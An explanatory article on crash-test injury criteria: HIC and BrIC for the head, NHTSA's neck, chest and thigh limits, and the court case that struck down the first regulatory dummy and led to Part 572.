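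Other published curves put the risk at the limit much lower. At the 2005 workshop, Narayan Yoganandan of the Medical College of Wisconsin put the chance of skull fracture at 5 percent for a score of 700 and 50 percent for a score of 1,450. Different statistical methods could explain much of the gap. Hertz's method uses every result, while Eppinger and colleagues describe an older method that bases the whole curve on two results, the lowest score with an injury and the highest without one.

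The risk at a given score also depends on the type of injury. Namjoshi and colleagues cite a risk of life-threatening brain injury below 5 percent at a score of 700. The risk of concussion is far higher. Participants at the workshop heard that athletes have an even chance of mild brain injury at a HIC15 of 230, and *A biomechanical study of neck strength and impact dynamics* (2025) cites concussions at about 250. If those figures apply to car crashes, many cars that pass by a wide margin could still leave an occupant concussed.

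Age also shifts the curve. *The Head AIS 4+ Injury Thresholds for the Elderly Vulnerable Road User* (2021) uses reconstructed accidents to estimate that elderly people have a 50% chance of severe head injury (AIS 4 or worse) at a HIC of 1,082. On an earlier NHTSA curve, the 50% point was 1,440.

### The case against HIC

Critics have long objected that HIC leaves out rotation, which many researchers consider the main cause of diffuse brain injury. Newman (1980) went further in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing* and called the whole concept invalid, because no general formula could link the head's measured motion to injury inside it.

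Defenders answer that a blow that accelerates the head hard in a straight line usually spins it hard too, so limiting one kind of motion also limits the other. Newman himself told the 2005 workshop that the two are strongly correlated in experiments. In a review of 17 racing car crashes that Andrew Mellor of the motor sport federation FIA presented there, HIC was almost always proportional to both.

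King, Yang and colleagues (2003) found in *Is Head Injury Caused by Linear or Angular Acceleration?* that a helmet greatly reduced the head's linear acceleration in an impact but did not change its angular acceleration. If only angular acceleration injured the brain, helmets should not protect it, yet they do. The researchers suggested looking at how the brain itself deforms.

Later tests by NHTSA researchers explain why both sides could find support. In *Development of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*, Takhounts, Craig and colleagues (2013) struck dummy heads with a pendulum and used a computer model to estimate the strain in a human brain. For padded blows straight to the face of the average-male dummy, HIC accounted for 92 percent of the variation in one measure of strain. That fell to 22 percent across all directions and paddings for the same dummy, and to 8 percent across all seven dummies.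 HIC can therefore rank similar blows well but fail to compare a straight blow with a glancing one.

The original drops were onto the forehead, which makes them a weak basis for judging side impacts. James McElhaney of Duke University told the workshop that studies of monkeys and people suggest the head tolerates only half as much from the side as from the front. This is a serious objection to using the same number in side impacts, though only a mild one to a frontal standard. A dummy's head also doesn't respond exactly like a cadaver's. *Comparison of Head Acceleration Injury Indices in Cadaver Skull Fracture* (Hodgson and Thomas, 1971) reported that, in frontal drops from similar heights, a dummy of the time had higher severity scores than cadavers whose skulls fractured, so a threshold from cadavers would have been too strict for that dummy.

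The original data were thin, but later evidence has partly made up for this. *Head Injury Risk Assessment for Forehead Impacts* (1996) added more cadaver tests to the fracture data. It also compared the predictions of a HIC risk curve with how much head injuries fell after the introduction of air bags and better football helmets, and concluded that the curve was effective. Namjoshi and colleagues repeat the claim that HIC has considerably reduced head injuries in car crashes for over three decades. This gives the formula too much credit, because belts, air bags and padding provided the protection, and we can't know what would have happened under a different criterion. HIC did give engineers a reason to soften whatever the head might hit, which probably helped protect the brain as well as the skull.

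Participants at the 2005 workshop generally agreed that crash helmet standards should not use HIC. The workshop's sponsor, the Snell Memorial Foundation, had a stake in the question because its own helmet standard does not use HIC. The FIA's helmet standard did use it, with a limit of 3,500 compared with 2,400 in the European standard for motorcycle helmets, but Mellor said there was no empirical evidence that the higher limit reduced injuries or deaths.

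### A criterion for rotation

Takhounts and colleagues developed the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC) for use alongside HIC. In American crash data from 1997 to 2011, they counted roughly 6,500 serious brain injuries a year among belted occupants in frontal and side crashes, and the risk had not fallen over the previous decade.

Researchers had no measured human brain injuries to fit, so they began with 67 experiments on rhesus monkeys, baboons and miniature pigs. They scaled each animal's head motion to human size and applied it to two computer models of the human head. For each run, they calculated the greatest stretch anywhere in the brain and the fraction of the brain that stretched by more than 25 percent. They then compared these strains with the animals' injuries to produce risk curves for severe brain injury. The risk was 50 percent when about half the brain stretched by more than 25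 percent.

A crash laboratory needs something it can measure in a dummy, so the group then looked for the head motion that best tracked strain. They used 190 pendulum impacts and 223 crash tests. In the pendulum impacts, the head's peak rotational speed tracked strain best, and its rotational acceleration tracked it poorly. The model brain also tolerated more speed in some directions than in others, which led to this formula:

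BrIC = √[ (ωx / 66.25)² + (ωy / 56.45)² + (ωz / 42.87)² ]

Each ω is the peak rotational speed about one axis, in radians per second: x for tilting the head toward a shoulder, y for nodding, and z for turning left or right. The divisor is smallest for z, which means that turning is the most dangerous at a given speed. The three peaks can occur at different moments.

Take a head that nods at 40 radians per second, or about six turns a second, and turns sideways at 20. Its BrIC is 0.85. The recommended risk curve works out as

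P(AIS 4+) = 1 − exp[ −(BrIC / 1.20)^2.84 ]

which gives this head a 31 percent chance of severe brain injury. A BrIC of 1 stands for roughly an even chance.

For milder injuries, the group had to borrow from HIC. They assumed that the steps between grades of severity were proportionally the same for both criteria, which put the even chance of an AIS 2 injury, such as a concussion, at half the score for AIS 4. They called this a first approximation. The resulting curve puts an even chance of concussion at 27 radians per second, close to the 28 found in a study of college football players. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the players' helmets did not measure rotational speed directly and researchers had to estimate it.

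Other human evidence suggests that the curves greatly overstate the risk. In the Navy's 15 g sled runs, volunteers' heads nodded at up to 35 radians per second without injury. BrIC at that speed is 0.62, for which the curves predict a two-thirds chance of an AIS 2 injury and a 14 percent chance of a severe one on every run. BrIC may be wrong here because it has no term for duration, and a head that gathers speed slowly probably strains the brain less than one that gathers speed abruptly.

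Crash records also suggest that the BrIC curve overstates risk. Takhounts and colleagues estimated from these records that a 45-year-old in a full frontal crash with a speed change of 60 km/h has a 0.4 percent chance of severe brain injury. The BrIC curve gives a risk that low only at a score of about 0.17, which corresponds to the head nodding at less than 10 radians per second. A belted driver's head almost certainly turns faster than that in such a crash. These mismatches are stronger evidence against the risk curves than against measuring rotation, because a badly calibrated score can still rank cars in the right order.

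NHTSA nevertheless proposed in 2015 to use both HIC15 and BrIC, with its own risk curves, in the American star ratings. In response, Laituri, Henry and colleagues derived replacements for the BrIC curves in *New Risk Curves for NHTSA's Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC)* (2016). As of 2026, FMVSS 208 still has no limit on head rotation. Takhounts and colleagues had declined to propose a BrIC of 1.0 as a legal limit because they first wanted to see how the benefits changed when engineers tuned belts and air bags for BrIC alone, HIC alone, and both together.

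## How were limits set for the neck, chest and legs?

NHTSA had to turn risk curves into limits for the neck, chest and legs, as it did for the head. It worked out most of these limits in debate with carmakers and safety groups while writing its advanced air bag rule of May 2000, which Congress had ordered after air bags killed children and small adults.

### From a reading to a probability

The most direct evidence comes from matched-pair tests, which subject a dummy and a cadaver to the same impact and relate the dummy's reading to the cadaver's injuries. *Injury Criteria for Side Impact Dummies* includes pelvic impact data for both cadavers and the EuroSID-1 side-impact dummy. Without matched pairs, researchers measure the load on the cadaver and must estimate how the dummy would have responded.

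Each test usually gives only an upper or lower bound on a bone's strength. If a thigh bone breaks in a test with a peak load of 9 kilonewtons (kN), its strength was 9 kN or less, since it may have cracked before the peak. If it survives, its strength was above 9 kN. Statisticians call such data censored. Averaging the peak loads from the tests that broke bones would not give the average strength, because those loads depend on how hard the experimenter chose to hit the bones.

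Logistic regression deals with this by estimating the probability of injury at each reading:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

Here x is the reading, α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed results most probable. For each pair it tries, it multiplies together P for every injured cadaver and 1 − P for every uninjured one.

NHTSA's curve for the thigh gives the risk of a moderate or worse injury (AIS 2+), where F is the peak force along the thigh bone in kN:

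P = 1 / (1 + e^(5.795 − 0.5196F))

For a reading of 7 kN, the exponent is 5.795 − 3.637 = 2.158. Since e^2.158 is about 8.65, P is 1/9.65, or 10 percent. By this curve, about ten in a hundred people who took the blow that produced this reading would have such an injury. The risk is 35 percent at 10 kN and 50 percent at about 11.2 kN.

Survival analysis, a related method, uses the load at failure where a medical study would use the time of death. It can combine censored results with tests in which a sensor recorded the moment of fracture. Its curves usually show zero risk at zero load, whereas a logistic curve never reaches zero. For example, NHTSA's logistic curve for serious neck injury gives a 4 percent risk at zero load.

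The carmakers' association, AAMA, preferred the older Mertz-Weber method, which uses only two results. Eppinger and colleagues compared the methods on simulated specimens of known strength. In each of six runs, they applied random loads to 100 specimens. The load that would break 20 percent of the population was 44 units. On average, logistic regression estimated this load at 46 and the Mertz-Weber method at 52, which would actually break about 31 percent. In one run, the Mertz-Weber method treated the specimen that broke under the lowest load, 35, as the weakest, although another specimen with a strength of only 11 had broken under a load of 42. With 50 specimens, neither method was accurate, which is worrying because the real datasets for the skull and chest contained 54 and 63 tests.

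Researchers must also allow for the age and condition of the bodies. They can add age to the formula as a second variable and calculate the curve for a 45-year-old, for example. NHTSA made a rougher correction for the chest. Its cadavers had an average age of 58, compared with about 30 for drivers in frontal crashes. Living animals had 26 percent fewer rib fractures than dead ones at the same chest deflection, and autopsies find fractures that X-rays miss. This evidence supports a downward correction, so Eppinger and colleagues relabelled the 50 percent point on the cadaver curve as 25 percent for living people, though the size of the correction was a judgement.

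### The neck: pigs and a child dummy

The combined neck criterion, Nij, grew out of two studies from 1982 and 1984. Researchers exposed young pigs to inflating air bags at close range, then put a dummy of a three-year-old child in the same positions. They chose pigs for their anatomy and stage of development. Prasad and Daniel, who ran the later study, concluded that a neck criterion should add tension, which stretches the neck, to extension, which bends it backward. Both loads stretch the tissues at the front of the neck, so together they can cause an injury that neither would cause alone.

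NHTSA extended the idea to compression and forward bending:

Nij = F / F_int + M / M_int

F is the force along the neck, and M is the bending moment where the skull meets the spine. F_int and M_int are constants called critical intercepts. Each is the load that would bring Nij to 1.0 by itself. The letter i stands for tension or compression, and j for forward or backward bending. A computer calculates Nij at every instant and keeps the highest value, since the peak force and the peak bending often come at different times. The *Supplement* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 2000) to the agency's criteria report gives the final intercepts:

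| Dummy | Tension (N) | Compression (N) | Forward bending (Nm) | Backward bending (Nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average male | 6,806 | 6,160 | 310 | 135 |
| Small female, in a crash | 4,287 | 3,880 | 155 | 67 |
| Small female, close to the air bag | 3,880 | 3,880 | 155 | 61 |
| Six-year-old | 2,800 | 2,800 | 93 | 37 |
| Three-year-old | 2,120 | 2,120 | 68 | 27 |

Suppose the average-male dummy records 3,000 newtons of tension and 60 newton-metres of backward bending at the same moment. Nij is 0.441 + 0.444, or about 0.89, which is within the limit. The same loads on the small female dummy in a crash test give 1.60, well over the limit.

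Researchers derived the other dummies' limits from the three-year-old's by scaling the bending intercepts with the cube of neck circumference and the force intercepts with its square. They also adjusted for how tendon strength varies with age. This was a long extrapolation, but there was hardly any direct evidence on children. One of the few sources was an 1874 experiment in which an obstetrician measured how hard one could pull on the legs of stillborn babies before their necks failed.

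The intercepts apply to a dummy's neck and can be far from what a human neck would withstand. The earlier limit for backward bending, 57 newton-metres, was based on ligament damage in one small cadaver, scaled up to an average man. The new intercept is more than twice as high, partly because the Hybrid III's neck is too stiff. In computer simulations of an air bag striking a driver, the Hybrid III model registered 173 newton-metres and the human model registered 72.

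NHTSA's curve, fitted to the pig data, gives a 22 percent risk of serious neck injury at an Nij of 1.0. For belted people in cars with air bags, the curve predicted neck injuries in about 12 percent of crashes like those in the government's rating tests. The rate in crash records was 3 to 7 percent. NHTSA considered this close enough to use the pig curve for people without adjustment. The agency also reconstructed five real crashes with the six-year-old child dummy. Nij was far above 1.0 in the three crashes that had seriously or fatally injured a child, and below 1.0 in the two that had caused minor injuries. This suggests that Nij can distinguish minor injuries from severe ones, but five crashes are too few to show whether the limit should be 0.8, 1.0 or 1.3.

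### The chest: three ways to measure a blow

Acceleration measures how abruptly the chest as a whole stops, and deflection measures how far it caves in. Lau and Viano of General Motors added a third measure, the viscous criterion, because soft organs such as the lungs tolerate a slow squeeze better than a fast one. At each instant, the speed at which the chest is caving in is multiplied by the fraction of the chest's depth already lost, and the highest product is the score. A chest compressed by 20 percent and still caving in at 3 metres per second gives a product of 0.6 metres per second.

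NHTSA compared these measures in sled tests on cadavers restrained by seat belts, air bags, or both. Bands around each chest tracked its shape at five points. Eppinger and colleagues then took pairs of cadavers with different injury outcomes and counted how often each measure gave the more severely injured one the higher risk, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Measure | Pairs ranked correctly |
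|---|---|
| Deflection at the upper centre of the chest | 63% |
| Largest deflection at any of the five points | 75% |
| Viscous criterion | 75% |
| Acceleration of the spine | 75% |
| Acceleration and largest deflection combined | 85% |

These scores probably overstate the formulas' accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tested the formulas on the same 63 cadavers they had used to fit them. The weakest measure in the table is the closest to what the Hybrid III records, because the dummy's only deflection gauge sits behind the breastbone. The largest deflection came at that point in only a quarter of the tests. A belt or the rim of a steering wheel could crush the lower ribs while the centre of the chest moved much less.

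NHTSA turned the best predictor into the Combined Thoracic Index, which divides acceleration by 90 g and deflection by 103 mm and adds the results. In 1998 it proposed a limit based on the index. Carmakers objected that the limit would lead to more aggressive air bags or softer car bodies, and questioned some of the data. NHTSA dropped eight of the original 71 tests, four of them because the cadaver's head had hit the sun visor. It put off using the index in law until it had more data, but still used it to estimate injuries for its economic analysis.

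The law therefore limits acceleration and deflection separately. A chest that reaches both limits in the same crash, 60 g and 63 mm, has an index of 1.28, which corresponds to a 71 percent chance of serious injury on the index's risk curve.

Carmakers proposed limiting the speed of chest deflection for people very close to an air bag, to protect the heart and aorta. NHTSA declined because laboratories had no agreed way to calculate that speed. Differentiating the deflection signal amplifies its noise, and integrating acceleration lets small errors build up. The viscous criterion has the same practical difficulty because it also uses this speed. In cadaver tests, deflection correlated with chest injury better than its speed did, but none of those cadavers had soft-tissue injuries, the kind that speed should predict.

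The deflection limit differs between dummies mainly because their chests differ in depth. If two hearts are made of equally strong tissue, squeezing each chest by the same fraction of its depth should put the same stress on both hearts. The small female dummy's chest is 0.817 times as deep as the average male's, so the male's limit of 63 mm becomes about 52 mm for her. The limit for the three-year-old dummy is 34 mm.

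The limit also depends on how stiff the dummy is. The Hybrid III's chest moves realistically when struck at 4.6 metres per second or more, but may be too stiff at the 2 to 3.5 metres per second typical of belts and air bags in a 30 mph crash. If so, it compresses less than a person's chest would, and its reading understates the injury. A dummy with softer ribs would need a higher limit to give the same level of protection.

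### The thigh

Scaling the average-male dummy's 10 kN thigh limit by the cross-section of the thigh bone gives 6.8 kN for the small female dummy. Unusually, the carmakers asked for stricter limits of 9.07 kN for the male dummy and 6.19 kN for the female. NHTSA traced the 9.07 kN figure to a 1984 paper that cited four older studies but gave no explanation. None of those studies supported the figure. One had tested only four cadavers, another had used embalmed bodies, and the other two put the strength of the thigh bone above 10 kN. NHTSA relied instead on a 1989 analysis of 126 knee impacts, which estimated a 35 percent risk of a fractured thigh bone or kneecap at 10 kN.

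NHTSA called the difference between the two limits small and kept its own, although by its own risk curve the carmakers' lower limit would have cut the risk from 35 to 25 percent. It argued that a higher limit lets the legs absorb more of the crash energy and gives engineers more freedom to protect the head, neck and chest. Accepting more broken legs to prevent worse injuries is sensible, but NHTSA could not have settled that trade-off with a risk curve for the thigh.

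### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of the risk at a given reading often differ by a factor of two or more. The table compares NHTSA's curves with other estimates for the average-male dummy:

| Reading | Injury | NHTSA's curve | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nij of 1.0 | Serious neck injury | 22% | 5% (carmakers) |
| Chest deflection of 40 mm | Serious chest injury | 14% | 25% (belted occupants) |
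| Chest deflection of 51 mm | Serious chest injury | 21% | 40% (belted occupants) |
| Chest deflection of 76 mm | Serious chest injury | 48% | 50% (blunt impact), 95% (belted occupants) |
| Chest deflection of 64 mm | Severe chest injury (AIS 4+) | 11% | 5% (carmakers) |

The carmakers and NHTSA based their neck estimates on the same pig experiments, so the gap between 5 and 22 percent comes mostly from differences in statistical analysis. The figures for belted occupants are high because a belt concentrates its load on a narrow strip of the chest, and the dummy's central gauge can miss much of the resulting deflection.

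Injury risk curves are least reliable at the low risks expected in a safe car. Hayes, Erickson and Power (2007), in *Forensic Injury Biomechanics*, report that four common types of curve fit injury data about equally well and differ noticeably only where the risk is below 10 percent or above 90 percent, because few tests fall there. NHTSA's neck curves are even inconsistent with each other at low readings. At an Nij of 0.5, they give a 10 percent chance of a serious or worse injury and an 11 percent chance of a severe or worse one, which is impossible because every severe injury also counts as serious or worse. The curves are better suited to comparing two designs than to predicting how many people a safe car will injure.

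### How NHTSA chose the limits

Choosing a limit also means deciding which injuries to count. AAMA wanted to base the chest limit on severe injuries because serious ones are mostly broken ribs, which children rarely suffer. The choice matters because death rates rise steeply with severity. Hayes and colleagues put the rate at roughly 1 to 2 percent for serious (AIS 3) injuries, 8 to 11 percent for severe (AIS 4) injuries and more than 50 percent for AIS 5 injuries. AAMA proposed a limit of 64 mm, but NHTSA chose 63 mm to match Canada's.

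For the neck, NHTSA asked in 1998 whether the limit on Nij should be 1.0 or 1.4. Honda, Volvo and the air bag maker Autoliv favoured 1.4, with Autoliv arguing that a lower limit would delay new safety systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the consumer group Public Citizen wanted 1.0. Several carmakers asked the agency to wait for international experts to agree on the new criteria, but NHTSA refused because people were dying in the meantime.

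In November 1999 it chose 1.0, but with slightly higher intercepts for adults, which made the test easier to pass. Scaling up from the child had given a tension intercept of 6,170 newtons for the average man. Eppinger and colleagues rejected that as too high, because experiments had put adult neck strength at 3,300 to 4,500 newtons. They set the intercept at 4,500.

Carmakers then proposed an intercept of 6,806 newtons, together with separate limits of 4,170 newtons on tension and 4,000 on compression. Part of the increase was based on the claim that people who see a crash coming tense their neck muscles. In 1999 NHTSA had called a similar increase imprudent because many passengers do not see the crash coming. In March 2000 it acknowledged that nobody had data on the size of the effect, but accepted the carmakers' figures for adults in normal seating positions.

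The separate limits made the rule stricter for a neck under almost pure tension, but the higher intercepts made it more lenient for mixed loads. The earlier example of 3,000 newtons and 60 newton-metres would have scored 1.15 and failed under the November proposal, with a predicted risk of about 28 percent on NHTSA's curve. Under the final rule, it scores 0.89 and passes, with a predicted risk of 18 percent on the same curve, although there was no new evidence about injuries.

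NHTSA also checked whether existing cars could meet the limits. In its rating tests of 1996 to 1999 models, every average-male dummy met the 63 mm deflection limit and more than 90 percent met the Nij limit, so most makers had to change little to comply with those rules. In 30 mph crashes with belted small female dummies seated far forward, only 65 percent of the driver dummies met the neck limit. NHTSA still called the test practicable, because more than half the cars could already pass it.

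When researchers placed a dummy representing a six-year-old child with its chest against the instrument panel and set off the air bag, only 2 of 18 tests met the neck limit. NHTSA could still require the limit because, as its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2001) explains, carmakers could instead fit sensors that switch the air bag off when a child is in the seat.

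The speed of the test matters as much as the limit, since a car that keeps chest deflection under 63 mm at 25 mph may not do so at 30 mph. For unbelted dummies, NHTSA chose a maximum of 25 mph rather than 30 because it was not sure that makers could improve protection at high speed while also making air bags safer for people close to them. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) defends the lower speed as the option with "the least uncertainty for the occupants who have been most at risk". Consumer groups petitioned for 30 mph in passenger cars.

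NHTSA set a stricter limit on chest acceleration for the small female dummy than carmakers wanted. They proposed 73 g, which adjusted only for body size. NHTSA's own scaling for size gave 70 g. The agency then noted that women seriously or fatally injured by air bags had an average age of 50, and estimated that a woman's bones at that age have 88 percent of their strength at 35. Adjusting for this lowered the limit to 61.6 g, which NHTSA rounded to 60 g.

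In nine crash tests at 30 mph, the dummy's chest acceleration exceeded 60 g in three cars and never exceeded 73 g. In at least two of the three, film showed the dummy hitting the instrument panel, yet its chest had compressed by less than 15 mm. Those cars would have met both a 73 g limit and the deflection limit. Toyota, DaimlerChrysler and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers petitioned again for a 73 g limit after the rule came out, but the limit stayed at 60 g.

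## Why did a court strike down the first regulatory dummy?

By 1971, Standard 208 limited chest acceleration to 60 g, but two dummies that met the legal specification could give quite different readings in the same crash. Carmakers challenged NHTSA in court over this and won in December 1972. The federal appeals court's ruling, *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (6th Cir. 1972), is largely why American regulations now define a dummy down to its screws.

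The dispute was mostly about air bags. Only 20 to 30 percent of people used a lap belt, and 1 to 5 percent used a lap and shoulder belt together, so NHTSA wanted protection that worked without the occupant doing anything. From August 1975, every seat in a new car would have to provide it. Crash tests with dummies, including a 30 mph run into a barrier, would determine whether a car complied. Besides the chest limit, the standard limited the head score to 1,000 and the force on the upper leg to 1,400 pounds (about 6,200 newtons).

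NHTSA adopted Recommended Practice J963 of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) as its specification for the dummy. SAE had written J963 in general terms to describe a research tool. Its section on the head required little more than a structure shaped like a human head, with a cavity for ballast and instruments and a pliable covering. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told NHTSA that anyone who wanted such a dummy "must hire an engineer to complete the design".

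### What "objective" means

Judge John Peck, writing for the majority, interpreted the 1966 Act's requirement of "objective terms" as three conditions. A compliance test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A rational procedure must be able to show decisively whether the standard has been met. Compliance must also be judged by instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

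Peck took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety's own comments on the dummy. The Center, which was on NHTSA's side by the time of the case, warned the court against letting the tail wag the dog. Peck replied that the injury criteria and test procedures were the dog, and that a carmaker could attach whatever tail it liked.

The court found at least three faults in the J963 dummy:

- The specification did not adequately limit the neck's flexibility. A neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anywhere in between, which changed the forces on the head.
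- The test of the chest's stiffness allowed so much variation that two lawful dummies could record very different peak decelerations.
- The description of the head was too loose to control the forces that reached its accelerometer.

If a dummy's chest behaves like a simple spring and nothing else cushions the blow, peak acceleration rises with the square root of the chest's stiffness. By this rough calculation, doubling the stiffness would raise a passing result of 50 g to a failing 71 g. An air bag would reduce the difference, but a carmaker could not know by how much without knowing which chest NHTSA would use.

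This mattered because carmakers certify their own cars. A company whose car failed NHTSA's test faced a penalty of up to $1,000 per vehicle, to a maximum of $400,000, and a possible ban on sales. The majority thought a carmaker was entitled to some assurance that NHTSA's test results would agree with its own.

### The best dummy available

NHTSA had never claimed that the dummy was fully objective. When it first proposed J963, it conceded that the specification might not give "totally reproducible results", but called it the most complete one available. It gave much the same answer each time carmakers objected. But SAE's own dummy subcommittee had concluded in May 1971 that J963 could serve only as a guide, and a federal laboratory that NHTSA later took over reached a similar view that September. General Motors had also sent NHTSA a list of suggested changes.

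The court rejected NHTSA's defence that the dummy was the best available, because the Act requires objectivity and even the best dummy on the market may not provide it. NHTSA also promised to issue a better specification later, but the court thought this plainly inadequate because carmakers had to develop their restraints in the meantime.

NHTSA's other, more substantial promise was that if a car passed its maker's test but failed the agency's, NHTSA would disregard a failure caused by differences between the dummies. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory". NHTSA would have to judge whether the maker had tested properly, whether its dummy met the specification and whether the dummies explained the different results. An objective test was supposed to remove the need for such judgements.

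The court rejected the carmakers' broader argument that NHTSA could require only safety devices that were already developed. It held that the agency could force companies to develop new technology, even if they had to divert money and engineers to do it. It also found the requirement for automatic protection practicable and supported by the evidence. But it would not let NHTSA make companies develop the air bag and the instrument for testing it at the same time.

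The carmakers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted how a human body would respond. The court expressly left that question undecided because the inconsistent readings were enough to settle the case. A dummy that gave consistent readings would have met Peck's definition of objective even if those readings did not predict human responses. Carmakers might still have challenged it under the Act's separate requirement that a standard meet the need for safety.

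### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed that NHTSA could force new technology, but would have upheld the whole standard. He argued that the majority had confused a safety standard with the method of checking compliance. The Act lists the two separately in its section on research and cooperation, and it applies the word "objective" only to standards. Miller took the word to mean "measurable", and a limit of 60 g is measurable.

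The carmakers' trade association had asked Congress for a clause requiring that both safety devices and "the methods of testing for compliance" be feasible and available within a reasonable time, but Congress rejected it. Peck cited the rejection as evidence that NHTSA could demand devices that did not yet exist. Miller pointed out that the proposal also covered test methods, so the majority was giving carmakers half of what Congress had refused them.

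Miller argued on practical grounds that nobody had built a sophisticated dummy because nobody had needed one until air bags came along. He expected the two technologies to improve together, with carmakers contributing to both. In his view, NHTSA had to give carmakers a complete specification only a reasonable time before the deadline. The majority instead told NHTSA to finish the dummy first and then allow a reasonable time for the air bags. Miller feared that this would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives.

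Miller was probably right that the Act did not require the delay, and his reading of the rejected proposal is hard to answer. He was also right that objectivity comes in degrees, since no two crash tests give identical results. He was less convincing when he separated the limit from the instrument. A chest reading depends on both the car and the dummy, so "60 g" does not describe a definite level of safety unless the dummy's chest is also specified.

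NHTSA published a full specification eight months after the ruling, two years before the August 1975 deadline. This suggests that the dummy and the air bag could have been developed in parallel, as Miller wanted, and that the majority had not asked the agency for anything very difficult.

### Ford and the ignition interlock

The Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973) dealt with what remained of the standard. For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, NHTSA had allowed seat belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seat had buckled up. The belts for the driver and the right front passenger had to meet the injury criteria in tests with the same J963 dummy. Ford argued that these belts could not be tested without a valid dummy, so the court should send the whole amendment back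 to the agency.

The court removed only the injury criteria, which it treated as invalid along with the dummy. This went against Miller's distinction, though Miller sat on the panel and recorded no dissent. The interlock requirement stayed in force, and the front belts had to meet the older Standard 209 instead. That standard covers the belt itself, including its breaking strength, stretch, colourfastness and resistance to micro-organisms. Without a dummy, NHTSA could check whether a belt was strong but not whether it kept the wearer's chest below 60 g.

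Carmakers fitted interlocks to 1974 models, and drivers hated them. Congress banned the requirement that year, over the objections of safety advocates who thought interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, describe this episode as a presumably unintended result of the Chrysler ruling.

They also count Chrysler as one of NHTSA's six losses in the ten rulemaking cases it litigated between 1968 and 1978. In their account, such losses helped push the agency away from writing safety standards and toward recalling defective cars. Another law professor, Cary Coglianese, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence did not support the claim that rulemaking slowed and recalls surged. The dummy case is weak evidence for a retreat because NHTSA replaced the dummy so quickly.

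Truck companies later objected to the test methods in an air brake standard, calling them "nonobjective" in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). The Ninth Circuit found that the standard was neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect, but it based that finding on antilock brake failures on the road rather than on the tests.

### Hybrid II and Part 572

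In 1971 NHTSA noted that it could legally "freeze" a dummy's design with detailed blueprints, because a dummy is a measuring instrument and not a product the agency regulates. It thought this undesirable at the time. After losing in court, it froze a design, and on 1 August 1973 it published Part 572.

The first dummy in Part 572 represented an average-sized man. According to *Hybrid II 50th Male*, a product page from the dummy maker Humanetics, this dummy was Hybrid II, and aviation rules for testing aircraft seats also refer to it. About 250 drawings and specifications now define the dummy, in nine groups from the head to the legs.

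Drawings cannot fully control how rubber and foam behave, so Part 572 also sets performance tests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2020) gives these tests in the form they reached after amendments in 1977 and 1980. Three of them address the faults that the court had found:

| Fault in the J963 dummy | Test of Hybrid II |
|---|---|
| Neck flexibility | The head and neck swing on a pendulum that stops abruptly from about 23.5 feet per second. The head must rotate between 63 and 73 degrees, passing set angles at set times. |
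| Chest stiffness | A probe strikes the chest at 14 and then 22 feet per second. The force may not exceed 1,450 and 2,250 pounds, and the breastbone may not move in by more than 1.1 and 1.7 inches. |
| Head construction | The head falls 10 inches onto a steel plate. Its peak acceleration must be between 210 and 260 g. |

These tests reduce the differences between dummies but do not eliminate them. Two heads that pass can differ by 24 percent in peak acceleration when dropped from the same height. If their acceleration curves have the same shape and their speeds change by the same amount, the head at the top of the range has a HIC about 38 percent higher. Even the replacement dummy therefore fell short of the ideal of "identical results." A mechanical instrument can probably offer no more than consistent results within known bounds, and J963 had not provided those.

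The purpose clause of Part 572 calls for tools that are precise enough "to give repetitive and correlative results under similar test conditions" and that adequately reflect how well a vehicle protects human occupants. NHTSA thus took on the question of validity that the court had left open. But dropping a dummy's head onto a steel plate can show only that it behaves like another dummy's head.

Part 572 describes instruments and imposes no duties by itself. An instrument becomes part of a safety standard's test procedure when the standard refers to it. This arrangement keeps the instrument formally separate from the standard, as Miller wanted, but still gives carmakers the fixed specification that the majority demanded.

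Part 572 now describes 18 dummies and a headform for testing car interiors. Five dummies represent average-sized men, two small women, and eleven children from newborns to ten-year-olds. The newest, the Q3s, represents a three-year-old child, and NHTSA added it after the 2020 edition. Old dummies can stay on the list long after their main use has ended. Hybrid II is still there, although Standard 208 has specified only its successor, Hybrid III, for the average man since September 1997.

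### A jacket that nobody made to specification

A fixed specification can also preserve a mistake. The small female Hybrid III entered Part 572 in 2000. It has a sleeveless, foam-filled vinyl jacket over its ribs, which represents flesh and includes breasts. According to NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5TH Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025), none of the jackets manufactured since then met the specification. The two sheets of the official drawing showed the breasts in different positions.

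Two companies, First Technology Safety Systems (FTSS) and Denton, sold jackets that differed from the drawing and from each other. In 2003, FTSS asked NHTSA to change the specification to match its product. The agency refused in 2006, saying the differences had no significant effect if the seat belt was positioned correctly. But studies by the Canadian transport department and carmakers found that the two brands of dummy performed differently in the kinds of tests Standard 208 requires. The Canadian researchers found differences in chest deflection, which has a legal limit.

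Carmakers then asked NHTSA to test each model with the same brand of dummy they had used for it, and the agency agreed. This was more workable than the promise the Sixth Circuit had rejected, because NHTSA matched the dummies before the test and did not have to explain a disagreement afterwards. But two brands of dummy were now used to measure the same limit, so a carmaker could in principle pick the one that gave its car the lower reading.

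The arrangement became harder to maintain after the two dummy companies merged in 2010. The merged company stopped making both old jackets in 2015 and sold a new design that SAE had published in 2013. Jackets shrink and wear out, so NHTSA and the carmakers began to run short of the old ones.

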